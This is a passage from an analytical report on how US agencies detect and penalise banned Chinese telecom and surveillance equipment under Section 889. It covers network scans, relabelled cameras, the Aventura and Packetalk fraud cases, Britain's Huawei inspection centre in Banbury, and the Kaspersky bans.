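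The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury also searched their purchase records. These records include equipment that never connects to the network, but they may not show where a device is now.

Only the Defense Department sent people to inspect the equipment in person. Physical inspection also works for devices that are not connected to a network, but it takes a lot of time and staff. The inspectors were often facilities or logistics staff who judged a camera by its appearance, which works only if the maker can be recognized that way.

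### What the six departments found

GAO asked the departments what they had found between 2019 and August 2025, then asked each to search again. Each department ran the new search on a single day between September and December 2025. GAO's auditors reviewed screenshots of the search settings along with the detailed output, so they could check the new results themselves.

Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury reported no covered equipment connected to their networks in either period, though Homeland Security found and removed software from the banned companies. Energy's scan flagged one possible device, which officials thought the scan might have misidentified. The Defense Department found three devices in December 2025. It had blocked them from outside access and was working to remove them.

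Three is a small number for the Defense Department, which the government now also calls the Department of War. Its inspector general counts more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments, with over 3.2 million connected devices (DoW OIG, 2026). But the December scan covered only the perimeter of the department's network. The command that ran it can also review scans that the Army, Navy and other components run inside their own areas, and it has issued directives to the Army and Navy after finding covered equipment such as routers.

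The components' own scans have gaps too. DoW OIG reviewed 12 of its reports from March 2019 to May 2026 and found recurring problems, including networks that staff did not scan consistently. Those scans were for security flaws rather than Chinese manufacturers, but neither kind of search can find a device that nobody scans.

Some departments also had covered equipment that was not on their networks. The Treasury had analogue cameras in one building and was buying replacements. The Justice Department uses covered phones in countries where no other phones work on the local phone network. It has waivers for them from the Director of National Intelligence, and it tells agents not to connect them to the department's network or discuss sensitive operations on them.

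### Old equipment is lawful

Agencies may keep using covered equipment that they bought before the ban, and they had bought a lot of it. The State Department warned against Hikvision and Dahua cameras in May 2017, but parts of the Defense Department kept buying them until Congress acted in August 2018, according to the Defense Department's inspector general.

A Hikvision camera on an Army base may therefore have been bought lawfully in 2017, so its presence does not show that any contractor made a false statement. An investigator would also have to establish when the Army bought the camera, who sold it, and what the seller stated at the time. For older equipment, there may be no statement to check. State Department officials told GAO that equipment they had bought from resellers before the law could contain covered parts, because resellers then had no duty to disclose where their products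 came from.

Searches around the time of the ban found far more cameras than the recent ones did. In July 2019, a month before Part A took effect, the security company Forescout knew of at least 1,700 Hikvision and Dahua cameras still operating in places covered by the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Banned Chinese Security Cameras Are Almost Impossible to Remove* (2019). Biometric Update, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the count had passed 2,700 by October. Forescout did not have access to every federal network, so both figures are minimums, and the count may have risen only because the company had looked in more places.

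The decline since then is probably real, at least for cameras that a scan can recognise as Hikvision or Dahua. Cameras wear out, and agencies can no longer replace them with the same brand.

### The Defense Department's 2019 camera inventory

The Defense Department carried out the most thorough search in 2019, when its intelligence and security office asked components to list the covered video surveillance equipment at their sites. Only 17 of the 46 components took part, but nearly all the others were tenants of participating components or relied on them for security. The office estimated that the 17 were responsible for more than 75 percent of the spaces likely to contain such equipment.

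The components found more than 300 cameras and recorders from the five named companies on the department's network and more than 1,000 others on stand-alone systems. Even a perfect network scan would have missed about three quarters of these devices.

The office rated a device as high risk if it was both networked and in a secure space. Over 40 percent of the 300 devices, or at least 120, met both conditions. Officials discussed what to do about them between March and May 2021, could not agree, and took no further action at that time. As of August 2025, officials did not know whether the stand-alone devices were still in use. They thought most were gone, because the department usually replaces such equipment when its warranty expires and outdoor cameras last about five years. That is plausible, but it is not based on a second inspection.

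The 300 networked devices were only those made by the five named companies. The office had also given components a list of those companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and asked them to include equipment from several other firms that had disclosed that some of their products were covered. This wider count came to about 1,500 networked devices, so a search for the five names alone would have missed about four devices for every one it found. The wider count may be somewhat too high, because components had to list any video equipment from the firms that had made disclosures, even if only one of a firm's product lines was covered.

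For the 2025 searches, GAO asked departments to look only for the five companies, because there was no authoritative public list of affiliates. This was a reasonable way to give six departments the same task, but it makes the results comparable to the 300 devices of 2019 rather than the 1,500. If the 2019 ratio still held, the Defense Department's three devices would imply a total of about 15, still very few. The ratio may well have risen, though, because the ban gives everyone a reason to avoid the five names but much less reason to avoid the same camera under another name. The ratio also can't give a useful estimate for the four departments that found nothing.

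The low counts are decent evidence that these departments have removed most of the networked equipment openly branded as Huawei, Hikvision or another named company. They are weak evidence about affiliates' equipment and rebranded products, which made up most of the Defense Department's count of networked equipment in 2019.

### Cameras under other names

White-labelling weakens all four search methods. Inventories, purchase records and quick visual checks usually show only the brand on the label. A scan can identify the original maker if it recognises the maker's software or hardware address, but the seller may have changed these. Bloomberg reported that two cameras with identical Hikvision firmware (the software built into a device) could carry completely different labels. Honeywell, which sold relabelled cameras, said it could not track them even if asked. The Treasury learned of white-labelled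 cameras in its own buildings through a criminal investigation of the seller, Aventura.

People who examine rebranded equipment closely can often identify it. The Intercept (2021) and IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, compared equipment in federal purchase records with Dahua and Hikvision models. They concluded that the Air Force, Army, Navy, Department of Veterans Affairs and Office of the Secretary of Defense had all bought rebranded equipment since the ban.

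One of these purchases was an Amcrest-branded video recorder that the Army bought in September 2020 to store footage of fish near Walla Walla, Washington. IPVM identified it as a Dahua XVR4104 with a modified front panel. The side vents and rear port layout were identical, and the software was nearly the same apart from its colours. Another was a Lorex camera that the Air Force bought in May 2020. It matched a Dahua model down to the position of the screws, and Dahua had owned Lorex since 2018. IPVM also partly dismantled a Honeywell camera that looked like a Dahua model and found a Huawei processor inside.

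The companies disputed parts of this. Lorex said it was inaccurate to describe its business as rebranding Dahua products, and Amcrest said it designed its own products in Houston and had contract manufacturers build them. But Amcrest confirmed that its products did not comply with the ban.

The Army's buyers had noticed that neither Amcrest nor the reseller was on the list of prohibited companies, and the Army said it relied on sellers' assertions that they complied. The reseller said it did not know that the recorder might not be Amcrest's. The purchase is better evidence against contractors' statements than the network scans are, because the recorder was bought after the ban from a known seller. The Intercept's examples cannot show how common such sales are, because its reporters were looking for suspicious products.

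White-labelling is also a problem outside government. WHIO's *Internet-connected cameras made in China may be used to spy* carries an ABC News report on a Homeland Security bulletin. The bulletin estimated that hundreds of critical infrastructure organisations were using 12,000 Chinese-made cameras in early 2024. The number of such cameras on US networks had grown by up to 40 percent in a year despite an import ban, probably because of white-labelling. These figures cover more manufacturers than Section 889 does, so they can't be compared with the federal counts. The bulletin suggested giving more people tools for recognising relabelled Chinese cameras.

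### The 2017 search for Kaspersky software

In September 2017, three months before Congress banned Kaspersky, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to find and remove the company's products. The order, *Removal of Kaspersky-branded Products*, gave agencies 30 days to report which products they had found, how many devices were affected and how they had searched. They had 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to begin it. The order listed ten known products and excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, although the later statute covers that code.

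In November 2017, Jeanette Manfra of Homeland Security told a House subcommittee that about 15 percent of the agencies that had reported had found Kaspersky products (The Washington Times, 2017). The hearing transcript, the House Science Committee's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018), records that 96 of 102 agencies had reported by then, so about 14 had found the products. The other six agencies were very small and needed help with the search.

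Manfra believed that most of these agencies had received Kaspersky bundled with something else, such as a new computer, rather than choosing it. NASA had found it preinstalled on a small number of machines between 2013 and August 2017. Its procurement office had no record of buying the software, so a search of purchase records would have missed every copy. NASA removed the copies as it found them and reported in October that it had none, so the 15 percent leaves out at least one agency that had used the software earlier. The Defense Department, much of which was outside the order, ran its own search and found none of the listed products.

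By April 2018 all the civilian agencies had attested that they had no Kaspersky products or had removed them. Homeland Security had promised to check agencies' reports through "independent validation measures". But in February 2020 GAO reported that the department had relied on what agencies told it, because its scans could not reach inside their networks and it lacked the staff to check by hand. Of the 12 agencies GAO examined, ten had reported no Kaspersky products and two had reported finding and removing them.

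Agencies, like contractors, were reporting on themselves, but their reports were probably more reliable. An agency that found Kaspersky on its computers had to do some extra work, whereas a contractor that finds a Hikvision camera may lose a contract. Agencies also had to explain how they had searched. But the order covered only products that carried Kaspersky's name, which were the easy ones to find. Manfra told the subcommittee that her department was still working on how to find Kaspersky code inside other companies' software.

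### Traces of the maker

All of these searches depend on someone being able, in principle, to identify who made a device or program. An antivirus program normally has a publisher's name and recognisable files, and a camera has a circuit board, ports, firmware and chip markings. A company that rebrands a camera can easily change the logo and menu colours, but redesigning everything inside would defeat the purpose of buying a finished product. An investigator can therefore compare the Amcrest recorder with a genuine Dahua one.

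Most misses had ordinary causes, such as incomplete inventories, unscanned networks, missing lists of affiliates and inspectors who had only a label to go by. More money and staff would fix many of these problems. Components are harder to find, since a camera may have one company's name on the case, another's design and a third's processor. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Huawei's chips powered about 60 percent of surveillance cameras, so to find them all, inspectors would have to open many cameras from companies that were not banned.

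## Prosecutions, settlements and contract penalties

The Treasury learned of the relabelled cameras in its buildings because criminal investigators were already pursuing Aventura Technologies, the company that sold them. Aventura and seven people who ran or worked for it have since pleaded guilty. In 2024 prosecutors also charged the head of Packetalk, a company that sold cameras to police in New Jersey. Both prosecutions used ordinary fraud law. A contractor that lies about complying with Section 889 could also face a civil suit or lose its contracts, but the known penalties are few and mostly mild.

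### Aventura

Aventura sold surveillance cameras, automated turnstiles and similar equipment. It claimed to make them at its headquarters in Commack, New York, but had been importing its goods since at least 2006, mostly from China. According to the IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024), its sales between 2008 and November 2019 exceeded $112 million, including over $20 million in federal contracts. Early coverage, such as Security Magazine's *Aventura Technologies and Senior Management Charged with Fraud, Money Laundering* (2019), gives a lower total of $88 million because it counts only sales from November 2010 onward.

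At the company's plea hearing in March 2024, the prosecutor said that executives had worked with Chinese factories to remove Chinese characters from computer code and identifying marks from circuit boards. Warehouse workers replaced the Chinese shipping labels on boxes with new ones. The staff called this "Aventurizing" a product, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Transcript of Change of Plea Hearing* (2024). Visitors saw a fake laboratory with white coats left on the chairs. A distributor in Qatar who wanted proof that the cameras were American received a photograph of an assembly line in a Chinese supplier's factory in Hangzhou.

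Aventura therefore went further than the usual relabelling, which changes a logo and some menu colours. But it needed the manufacturers' help, and it kept missing signs of who had made the products. In November 2018 Jack Cabasso, who ran the company, complained to one supplier that the initials on its circuit boards were "the biggest problem", and the supplier agreed to remove them. Cabasso said Aventura had already lost several potential customers because of similar markings from another supplier. A month later the executives were arguing with a third manufacturer, whose name was visible in the data passing between its server and client software. A customer had also found branding in the operating system of a sample. Some private buyers were therefore looking inside the products and finding out who made them.

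The federal investigation of Aventura began with an anonymous tip in 2017, according to Federal Times' *This New York based company was just caught allegedly selling Chinese made* (2019). In August 2018 a member of the Air Force noticed Chinese characters on the screen of a body camera, one of 25 Aventura had sold to the service. A specialist downloaded the camera's firmware and found the logos of the Air Force, a Chinese manufacturer and China's Ministry of Public Security. Someone had saved all three with the same software, on a computer set to a Chinese time zone, so people at the factory apparently knew who was likely to use the camera.

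Customs officers then began intercepting Aventura's shipments and marking the goods with invisible ink. In March 2019 the Navy ordered a $13,500 night vision camera that Aventura's GSA price list described as American-made. The next month, officers at a shipping facility in Queens found a matching camera on its way from a Chinese manufacturer to Aventura, marked it and let it continue. Two weeks later it arrived at a submarine base in Connecticut. The officers did the same with turnstiles for a Department of Energy site in Tennessee, an order worth about $156,000. When an agent phoned Aventura about the turnstiles, a senior executive said they were made in New York.

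The evidence in this case was excellent. Investigators followed particular objects from a Chinese factory to an American government site, then caught the seller lying about them. They also had emails, bank transfers and import records. But ten investigative agencies worked on the case, and charges came about two years after the tip. The government could never do this for more than a handful of the hundreds of thousands of vendors in SAM.

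Aventura pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud and one count of illegal importation. The importation count was based on a customs law requiring foreign goods to carry the English name of their country of origin. The company agreed to dissolve itself and serve three years' probation, which keeps it under the federal court's supervision until the dissolution is complete. It also agreed to forfeit over 7,000 items of merchandise and more than $3 million in other assets, including its headquarters and its interest in a 70-foot yacht. It must pay restitution in an amount that the plea agreement left to the judge.

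Frances Cabasso, Jack's wife and the company's nominal president, received two years of supervised release in October 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jack Cabasso*. The court set sentencing of Jack Cabasso and the company for January 21, 2025.

None of these charges concerned Section 889, and they could hardly have done so, because the ban was in force for less than three months of the 13-year fraud. The charges cover August 2006 to November 2019, and Part A took effect in August 2019. The annual statement in SAM was introduced a month after the charges. Prosecutors did not name the Chinese manufacturers, so it isn't certain how many of the goods would have counted as covered equipment. The case is good evidence of how relabelling works and how investigators can expose it, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a contractor that lies about Section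 889 gets punished.

Aventura made one false formal statement that the government could easily have tested. It repeatedly certified to GSA that it was a woman-owned business, which let it compete for contracts reserved for such businesses. Its supposed owner, Frances Cabasso, was a bookkeeper at another firm nearby and rarely came to the office. In January 2014 a GSA employee emailed her to verify the company's status, and she replied that it was still certified. A private certifying company was more thorough and interviewed her, but prosecutors said she prepared for the interviews and told long, invented stories about founding and leading Aventura. The outside certificate added very little because the certifier also relied on what Aventura told it.

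### Packetalk

The Packetalk case is more directly about the ban. In January 2024 federal prosecutors charged Tamer Zakhary, chief executive of the New Jersey surveillance company, with three counts of wire fraud and one of making false statements. They allege that he told police departments the company's cameras were not banned under the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that contains Section 889, when a banned Chinese company had made them.

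State and local agencies in New Jersey bought at least $35 million of banned Chinese surveillance equipment, at least $15 million of it with federal COVID relief money, according to 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds to Buy Banned Chinese Surveillance Cameras*. The cameras came in different colours from the originals and without the manufacturer's logo. Audacy's *NJ CEO sold over $35M worth of banned Chinese surveillance cameras* (2024) dates the sales from August 2019, the month Part A took effect, to December 2022.

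404 Media identified the manufacturer as Dahua. But SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, reported that prosecutors did not name the company in their complaint and described it only as a partly state-owned technology company in the Binjiang District of Hangzhou. That description fits both Dahua and Hikvision, which have their headquarters in Binjiang and have state-owned shareholders. It makes little legal difference which company it was, since Section 889 names them both.

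Packetalk's customers were not federal agencies, so the contract clauses and SAM statements for federal contractors were not at issue. Section 889 also restricts what recipients of federal grants and loans may buy with that money, so it matters that relief funds paid for some of the cameras. The wire fraud charges avoid most of these complications. Prosecutors have to show that Zakhary deliberately deceived buyers to get their money, whether it came from the federal government or a town's own budget, but not that anyone breached a federal contract.

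If the allegations are true, the police departments asked the right question, or at least received an answer to it, but the answer was useless because it came from the person selling the cameras.

### Why civil cases are hard to bring

The False Claims Act seems better suited than criminal law to false Section 889 statements, because it requires a lower standard of proof. But there is little sign that it is routinely used to enforce the source bans. GSA's Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) investigates fraud on that agency's contracts. Its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025) for October 2024 to March 2025 describes six civil settlements and one court order. These concern matters such as leaked bidding information, rigged bids, company size and inflated labour rates, and none concerns Section 889 or Kaspersky. This is a small sample from one agency, so there may be relevant settlements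 elsewhere.

The main obstacle for the government is probably that the Act requires knowledge, while contractors only have to make a light search. The government would have its strongest case against a company whose records named the manufacturer, or whose managers had discussed hiding it, as Aventura's did. It would be unlikely to find such evidence at a company that had never asked its camera installer any questions.

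The false statement also has to matter to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government regularly pays in full while knowing that a contractor has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement doesn't matter to that decision. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the ban mattered little to GSA, because when it found banned items in its catalogue, it usually just removed them and continued the contract. The government would answer that Congress made the ban a condition of buying at all. That is a strong reply, but a company might still prefer its chances in court to a large settlement.

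Damages depend on what the government lost, and whistleblowers receive between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers. In a Part A case, the loss might be the price of a few cameras. The loss is even harder to measure in a Part B case, because the agency may have received the payroll software it paid for from a company that had a Hikvision camera in its warehouse. The government can argue that it would never have signed the contract and so lost the entire price. Unless a court accepts that argument, a whistleblower would be risking their job for very little money.

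Few people are in a position to blow the whistle. An employee can walk past a relabelled camera every day without noticing anything wrong, whereas an accountant who sees inflated bills knows there is a problem. Competitors have a motive to complain, but their complaints may be self-interested. In November 2016 Jack Cabasso of Aventura wrote to GSA accusing 12 other contractors of selling a particular Chinese manufacturer's products. Aventura was also buying from that manufacturer, and it imported about 1,800 pounds of the manufacturer's goods the following month.

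Some violations may also never lead to a legal case because contractors report and correct them. If the original statement was an honest mistake, the contractor replaces the equipment and there is nothing to sue over. A separate rule requires contractors to tell an agency's inspector general about credible evidence of certain federal crimes or of a False Claims Act violation, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes either. GSA OIG received five new disclosures under this rule in the six months to March 2025, on subjects such as overcharging and breaches of trade rules. Section 889 was not on the list, but contractors normally report covered equipment elsewhere, so its absence does not show that they aren't reporting it.

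### False statements that do lead to penalties

Officials do punish false statements in SAM about other things. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2025) for April to September 2025 describes Nicole Platt, who falsely certified that a construction company qualified for a programme for businesses in disadvantaged areas. The company won seven Army contracts worth $4.7 million and let a relative's firm, which did not qualify, control and carry out the work. Platt pleaded guilty to making false statements and received four months in prison.

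The owners of two fuel truck companies also went to prison that year, one for three months and the other for a year and a day. For eight years they had rigged bids to supply firefighting crews, while certifying every year in SAM that they set their prices independently. Together with related companies and people, they paid more than $1.88 million to settle the civil claims.

The closest parallel to Section 889 is the case of R&K Enterprises, which paid $2.6 million in December 2024 over a statement about its size. The government alleged that R&K transferred a contract to another company so that it would look small enough to bid, and falsely denied that the two companies were affiliated. Section 889 also depends on affiliation, because it covers the affiliates of Huawei and the other named companies. Investigators can use company records to trace ownership, but not to identify who made an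 unlabelled camera.

In these cases, the person making the statement also knew the truth from the start. People know whether they have agreed on prices with a rival, and they generally know who is doing the work on their own contracts, but a contractor can have no idea who made its cameras.

Cybersecurity cases show how the government can deal with a contractor's claim of ignorance. MORSECORP, a defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025 for failing to meet the security requirements in its Army and Air Force contracts. Such contractors report a score for how many of the required security controls they have in place. MORSECORP admitted that it did not update its score after receiving notice that the real one was much lower. The notice showed that the company knew its reported score was wrong. Contractors rarely receive a similar notice under Section 889, because no one has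 to assess their equipment. If a contractor had to commission an inspection and ignored the result, the government's case would be much more like the one against MORSECORP.

Penalties for passing off foreign goods as American are also well established. The Defense Contract Audit Agency's *LED Lighting Solutions and owner enter $300,000 civil settlement agreement* (2025) reports that a lighting company and its owner settled allegations that they sold foreign products to agencies in breach of the Buy American Act and the Trade Agreements Act, which restrict purchases by country of origin. The government also brought this case under the False Claims Act.

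Criminal sentences can be much heavier. A Brooklyn wholesaler received 40 months in prison for directing a scheme to make military uniforms and gear in China and sell them as genuine American products, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Rhode Island's *Leader of a Conspiracy to Manufacture, Import, and Sell Counterfeit Military Clothing* (2022). The court also ordered the wholesaler to forfeit $20 million in proceeds. Some of the gear was unsafe, which made the harm easier to explain to a judge than the possible future misuse of a camera.

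Country of origin is easier to investigate than the identity of a manufacturer. If customs officers see a crate arrive from China, they know that a "Made in USA" label on its contents is false. But if Aventura had marked its cameras "Made in China", as customs law requires, and sold them under its own name without revealing that a banned company had made them, the invisible ink would have shown only that the cameras came from China, which was already on the label. Investigators would have needed the emails, the import records or an inspection of the cameras' components to show that the sales violated Section 889.

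### Losing a product, a contract or the right to bid

Agencies can punish a contractor without going to court. They can remove a product from its contract, cancel the contract, or suspend or debar the company, which shuts it out of federal contracts generally. Debarment usually lasts up to three years and is probably the penalty that established contractors fear most. In the six months to March 2025, GSA's inspector general referred eight cases for possible suspension or debarment, and officials took 22 actions on those and earlier referrals. The referrals covered misconduct of all kinds, and the totals don't show whether any involved banned equipment.

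GSA found banned items on 23 contracts and mostly used the mildest remedy, removing the item and leaving the contract in place. The agency's inspector general concluded in July 2023 that GSA had "failed to address prohibited telecom items", in the words of MeriTalk, a government technology news site. GSA eventually cancelled the contract of a named company's subsidiary.

A reseller in this position had very little to lose. It could sell the product unless GSA noticed, in which case it lost a sale it had no right to make.

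Leniency makes sense for an honest first mistake, because cancelling contracts over every one would discourage sellers from checking their products. But when a seller listed a product again after its removal, GSA's notices could have served as proof of knowledge, which is usually hard to find. Pursuing a few repeat offenders would have taken little effort and shown other contractors that the statements mattered.

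### Does the threat work, or does no one notice?

Penalties may be rare because very few contractors break the rules. This is plausible for most contractors, since a company with millions of dollars in federal work has no good reason to risk debarment over a camera it could replace for a few hundred dollars. Recent searches of agency networks, which found only four suspect devices in six departments, also fit this explanation. So does the small number of lawsuits, because whistleblowers would have nothing to report about a contractor that has removed its Hikvision cameras.

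The other possibility is that violations are common but go undetected. Aventura sold Chinese equipment to the government on a GSA contract for over a decade before a tip and some stray characters on a screen exposed it. No routine check of its statements had done so. Sellers who hide the manufacturer's name more carefully, or who don't know it themselves, would be harder to catch.

Both explanations could be right, each for different equipment. The threat of losing contracts probably keeps openly branded Huawei and Hikvision products out of most contractors' offices, because they are easy to find and cheap to replace. It can't do much to keep out equipment whose origin the contractor doesn't know.

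Random inspections of contractors that deny using covered equipment would be the best way to learn whether penalties are rare because the rules deter violations or because violations go unnoticed. If inspectors found no covered equipment at 400 contractors, the true rate would very likely be below 1 percent, and the case for deterrence would be strong. If they found it at 40 of them, the rate would be around 10 percent, which would suggest that violations go unnoticed. Inspectors should also record whether each device carried its real maker's name, to distinguish contractors that ignored a Hikvision logo from those fooled by a false label.

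Agencies could also publish the number of Section 889 reports that contractors have filed. A total near the FAR Council's guess of 5 percent of contractors would mean that contractors were finding and reporting equipment. A very low total would be harder to interpret, because contractors might have nothing to report or might not be looking, and agencies could tell which only through the inspections.

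The Justice Department also has useful figures on whistleblower complaints about Section 889. Suits under the False Claims Act begin under seal, so the public can't see them while the government decides whether to join. If the department has received many complaints and turned most of them down, the obstacle is proof or money. If it has received almost none, either there are few violations to report or the people who work beside these cameras don't know what they are.

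## Inspecting a distrusted supplier's code instead of banning it

Section 889 excludes Huawei equipment without requiring anyone to examine it. Britain instead let telephone companies install Huawei equipment for a decade while a team of security-cleared engineers searched it for flaws. Kaspersky also offered to open its code to outside reviewers, but the US government banned its products.

### The centre in Banbury

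The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it and agreed its budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products HCSEC examined. HCSEC's staff, 38 people at the end of 2018, needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board reported on HCSEC's work each year to the government's National Security Adviser. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

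Huawei owned the centre that inspected its code, but Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major problems. The board's reports were also critical of Huawei.

Huawei supplied its source code, which the engineers searched with scanning tools. They also tested the equipment on replicas of British operators' networks. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. In 2018 they completed 39 product reviews and three reviews of operators' wider installations, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. They normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time, but in 2019 they found one so serious that they delayed giving Huawei the full details while the British side dealt with it.

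In its *1st Annual Report*, for 2014–15, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the arrangement had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this, and the next two reports offered no greater assurance.

### Was it the same code?

Telephone equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The inspectors had to establish that the binaries in British networks came from the source code they had read, because Huawei could have shown them clean code and shipped something else. Their test was to compile the source themselves and compare the result with the version that Huawei had released from China. The two could differ, as long as someone could explain the differences.

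This proved very hard, partly because Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. Huawei sent all the packages again by December 2017, and each contained more code than before.

The larger problem was that Huawei could not reliably build the same product twice. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its compilers could produce different output from the same source. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents. The NCSC chose four products for a trial, and by mid-2018 one had a repeatable build. But no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that weren't in use in Britain.

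By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the centre had matched eight product builds. Each match still required a special project rather than resulting from Huawei's normal development process, so the NCSC doubted that the matching would last. Britain's four mobile operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to review each one. Huawei said they all came from a global product line but gave the board no evidence, so the centre couldn't rely on other countries' reviews.

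None of this suggests that Huawei was swapping the code. A company planning a secret substitution would probably have kept better records. But an honest company with a chaotic build process can't prove that it shipped the code it showed inspectors, so they were left with much the same uncertainty as they would have had about a dishonest one.

### Hundreds of flaws, and no sign of sabotage

The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography.

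One review compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network traffic, and 304 partial copies. The full copies came from four different OpenSSL releases. The newer version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

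The same review found that programmers had got around Huawei's own rules. Copying data in memory without checking its length often creates security holes, so Huawei required its programmers to use safer copying functions. On one circuit board that handled untrusted traffic, about 11 percent of direct calls to memory-copying functions still used the unsafe kind. Elsewhere, programmers had defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that simply ran the unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

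The NCSC attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe they were the result of Chinese state interference. It warned that many kinds of attacker could exploit them, but knew of no case in which anyone had done so in Britain.

Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, which goes well beyond what the board wrote. The NCSC gave an opinion about what caused the defects that inspectors had found, and the inspectors could not yet match the code they read to the installed software. A saboteur could also create a backdoor by putting an unchecked memory copy in the right place, and it would look just like the hundreds of accidental ones. The NCSC's opinion is probably right, since the bad code was everywhere and not only where a spy would want it, but inspectors could not prove it by reading the code.

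The board therefore had two reasons for giving only limited assurance. It didn't know whether the inspected code was the installed code, and the code it did see was so poor that new flaws were likely in anything the centre hadn't yet examined. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

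The NCSC still thought the arrangement was the best way to manage the risk, and saw the discoveries as a sign that it was working. This defence is reasonable, because British operators learned far more about the weaknesses of their Huawei equipment than they would have from a supplier's certificate.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government decided that operators could keep using suppliers it considered high-risk, under certain conditions. One condition for Huawei was that the centre continue its work. On July 14 the government announced that operators must instead remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027.

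The stated reason was a change in American sanctions in May 2020, which tightened restrictions on foreign-made products that rely on American technology and threatened Huawei's supply of chips. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products. Huawei had already begun replacing American components in 2019, and the inspectors expected to have to do much more work on hardware to be as confident in the redesigned products. The United States had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so the technical reason may not have been the only one.

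The sanctions also obstructed the inspectors directly. The centre belonged to Huawei's British company, so it was on the American trade blacklist, which delayed some of its tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company to get it off the list.

The decision is weak evidence against code inspection in general. Britain did not announce finding a backdoor, and in 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, although the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products. Huawei equipment also remained in other parts of the network, where the NCSC still considered the centre essential. But the decision does show how much inspection depends on a product staying the same long enough to be inspected.

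### Why Homeland Security distrusted Kaspersky

*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives the fullest account of the reasons for the 2017 Kaspersky directive. It draws on a memo from Jeanette Manfra, the official who later updated Congress on the removal.

Manfra's first concern was the access antivirus software has, because it needs the highest privileges on a computer to defend it. The software could copy a file on the pretext of checking it for malware, install malicious code disguised as a security update, or ignore a malicious file. Kaspersky's products also automatically sent users' data to servers that were in Russia or accessible from there.

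Russian law was another concern. It allowed the FSB, Russia's security service, to compel Russian companies to help it and to intercept anything that crossed Russian networks. Kaspersky also needed licences from the FSB, which could make them conditional on cooperation. The memo added that the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had graduated from a KGB-sponsored institute and worked for the defence ministry, and that he reportedly remained close to intelligence officers.

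The personal ties are the weakest of these reasons, because the FSB could have compelled the company even if its founder had no connection to Russian intelligence.

Elaine Duke, the acting secretary who issued the directive, wrote that the risks existed "regardless of whether" anyone had already misused the products. Nextgov's *DHS offers new details on Kaspersky ban* (2017) reported that her order left out Kaspersky's threat intelligence and training services. That exclusion makes sense if the worry was software with deep access to government computers. Congress's later ban covered those services too.

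### Kaspersky's offer

In July 2017 Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security offering any information or assistance that would help an investigation. The department replied in August that it would be in touch shortly. The company next heard from the department in September, when it issued the directive.

That October the company announced its Global Transparency Initiative, which would let outside experts review its source code and updates at "transparency centres". In late November 2017 company officials discussed with Homeland Security ways to reduce the risk, but a week later Duke confirmed the directive unchanged. The first centre opened in Zurich in 2018, and Kaspersky began moving customers' data processing to Switzerland.

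The government explained its objections to such safeguards more fully in 2024, when the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States. The department knew about the transparency initiative, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* cites. Kaspersky again proposed safeguards during the review, and the department rejected them, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Its central argument, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), was that antivirus software "necessarily" runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and that none of the possible safeguards would have dealt with the technical risks.

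Kaspersky proposed, among other things, to prevent malicious code from reaching users' devices. According to Better Regulation's *BIS issues first ICTS ban prohibiting sales and updates to Kaspersky products*, the department answered that the company could still pass what it knew about those devices to hackers, who could then target them. Reviewing the code would not rule this out. Antivirus programs normally collect information about the computers they run on, so a reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong, even if someone in Moscow later misused that information.

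Updates are just as difficult to inspect. The Banbury engineers aimed to review each product every two years, while antivirus programs typically download new detection rules several times a day.

### Two court rulings

Kaspersky challenged the statutory ban as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. The statute names Kaspersky, so the dispute was about whether the ban was a punishment.

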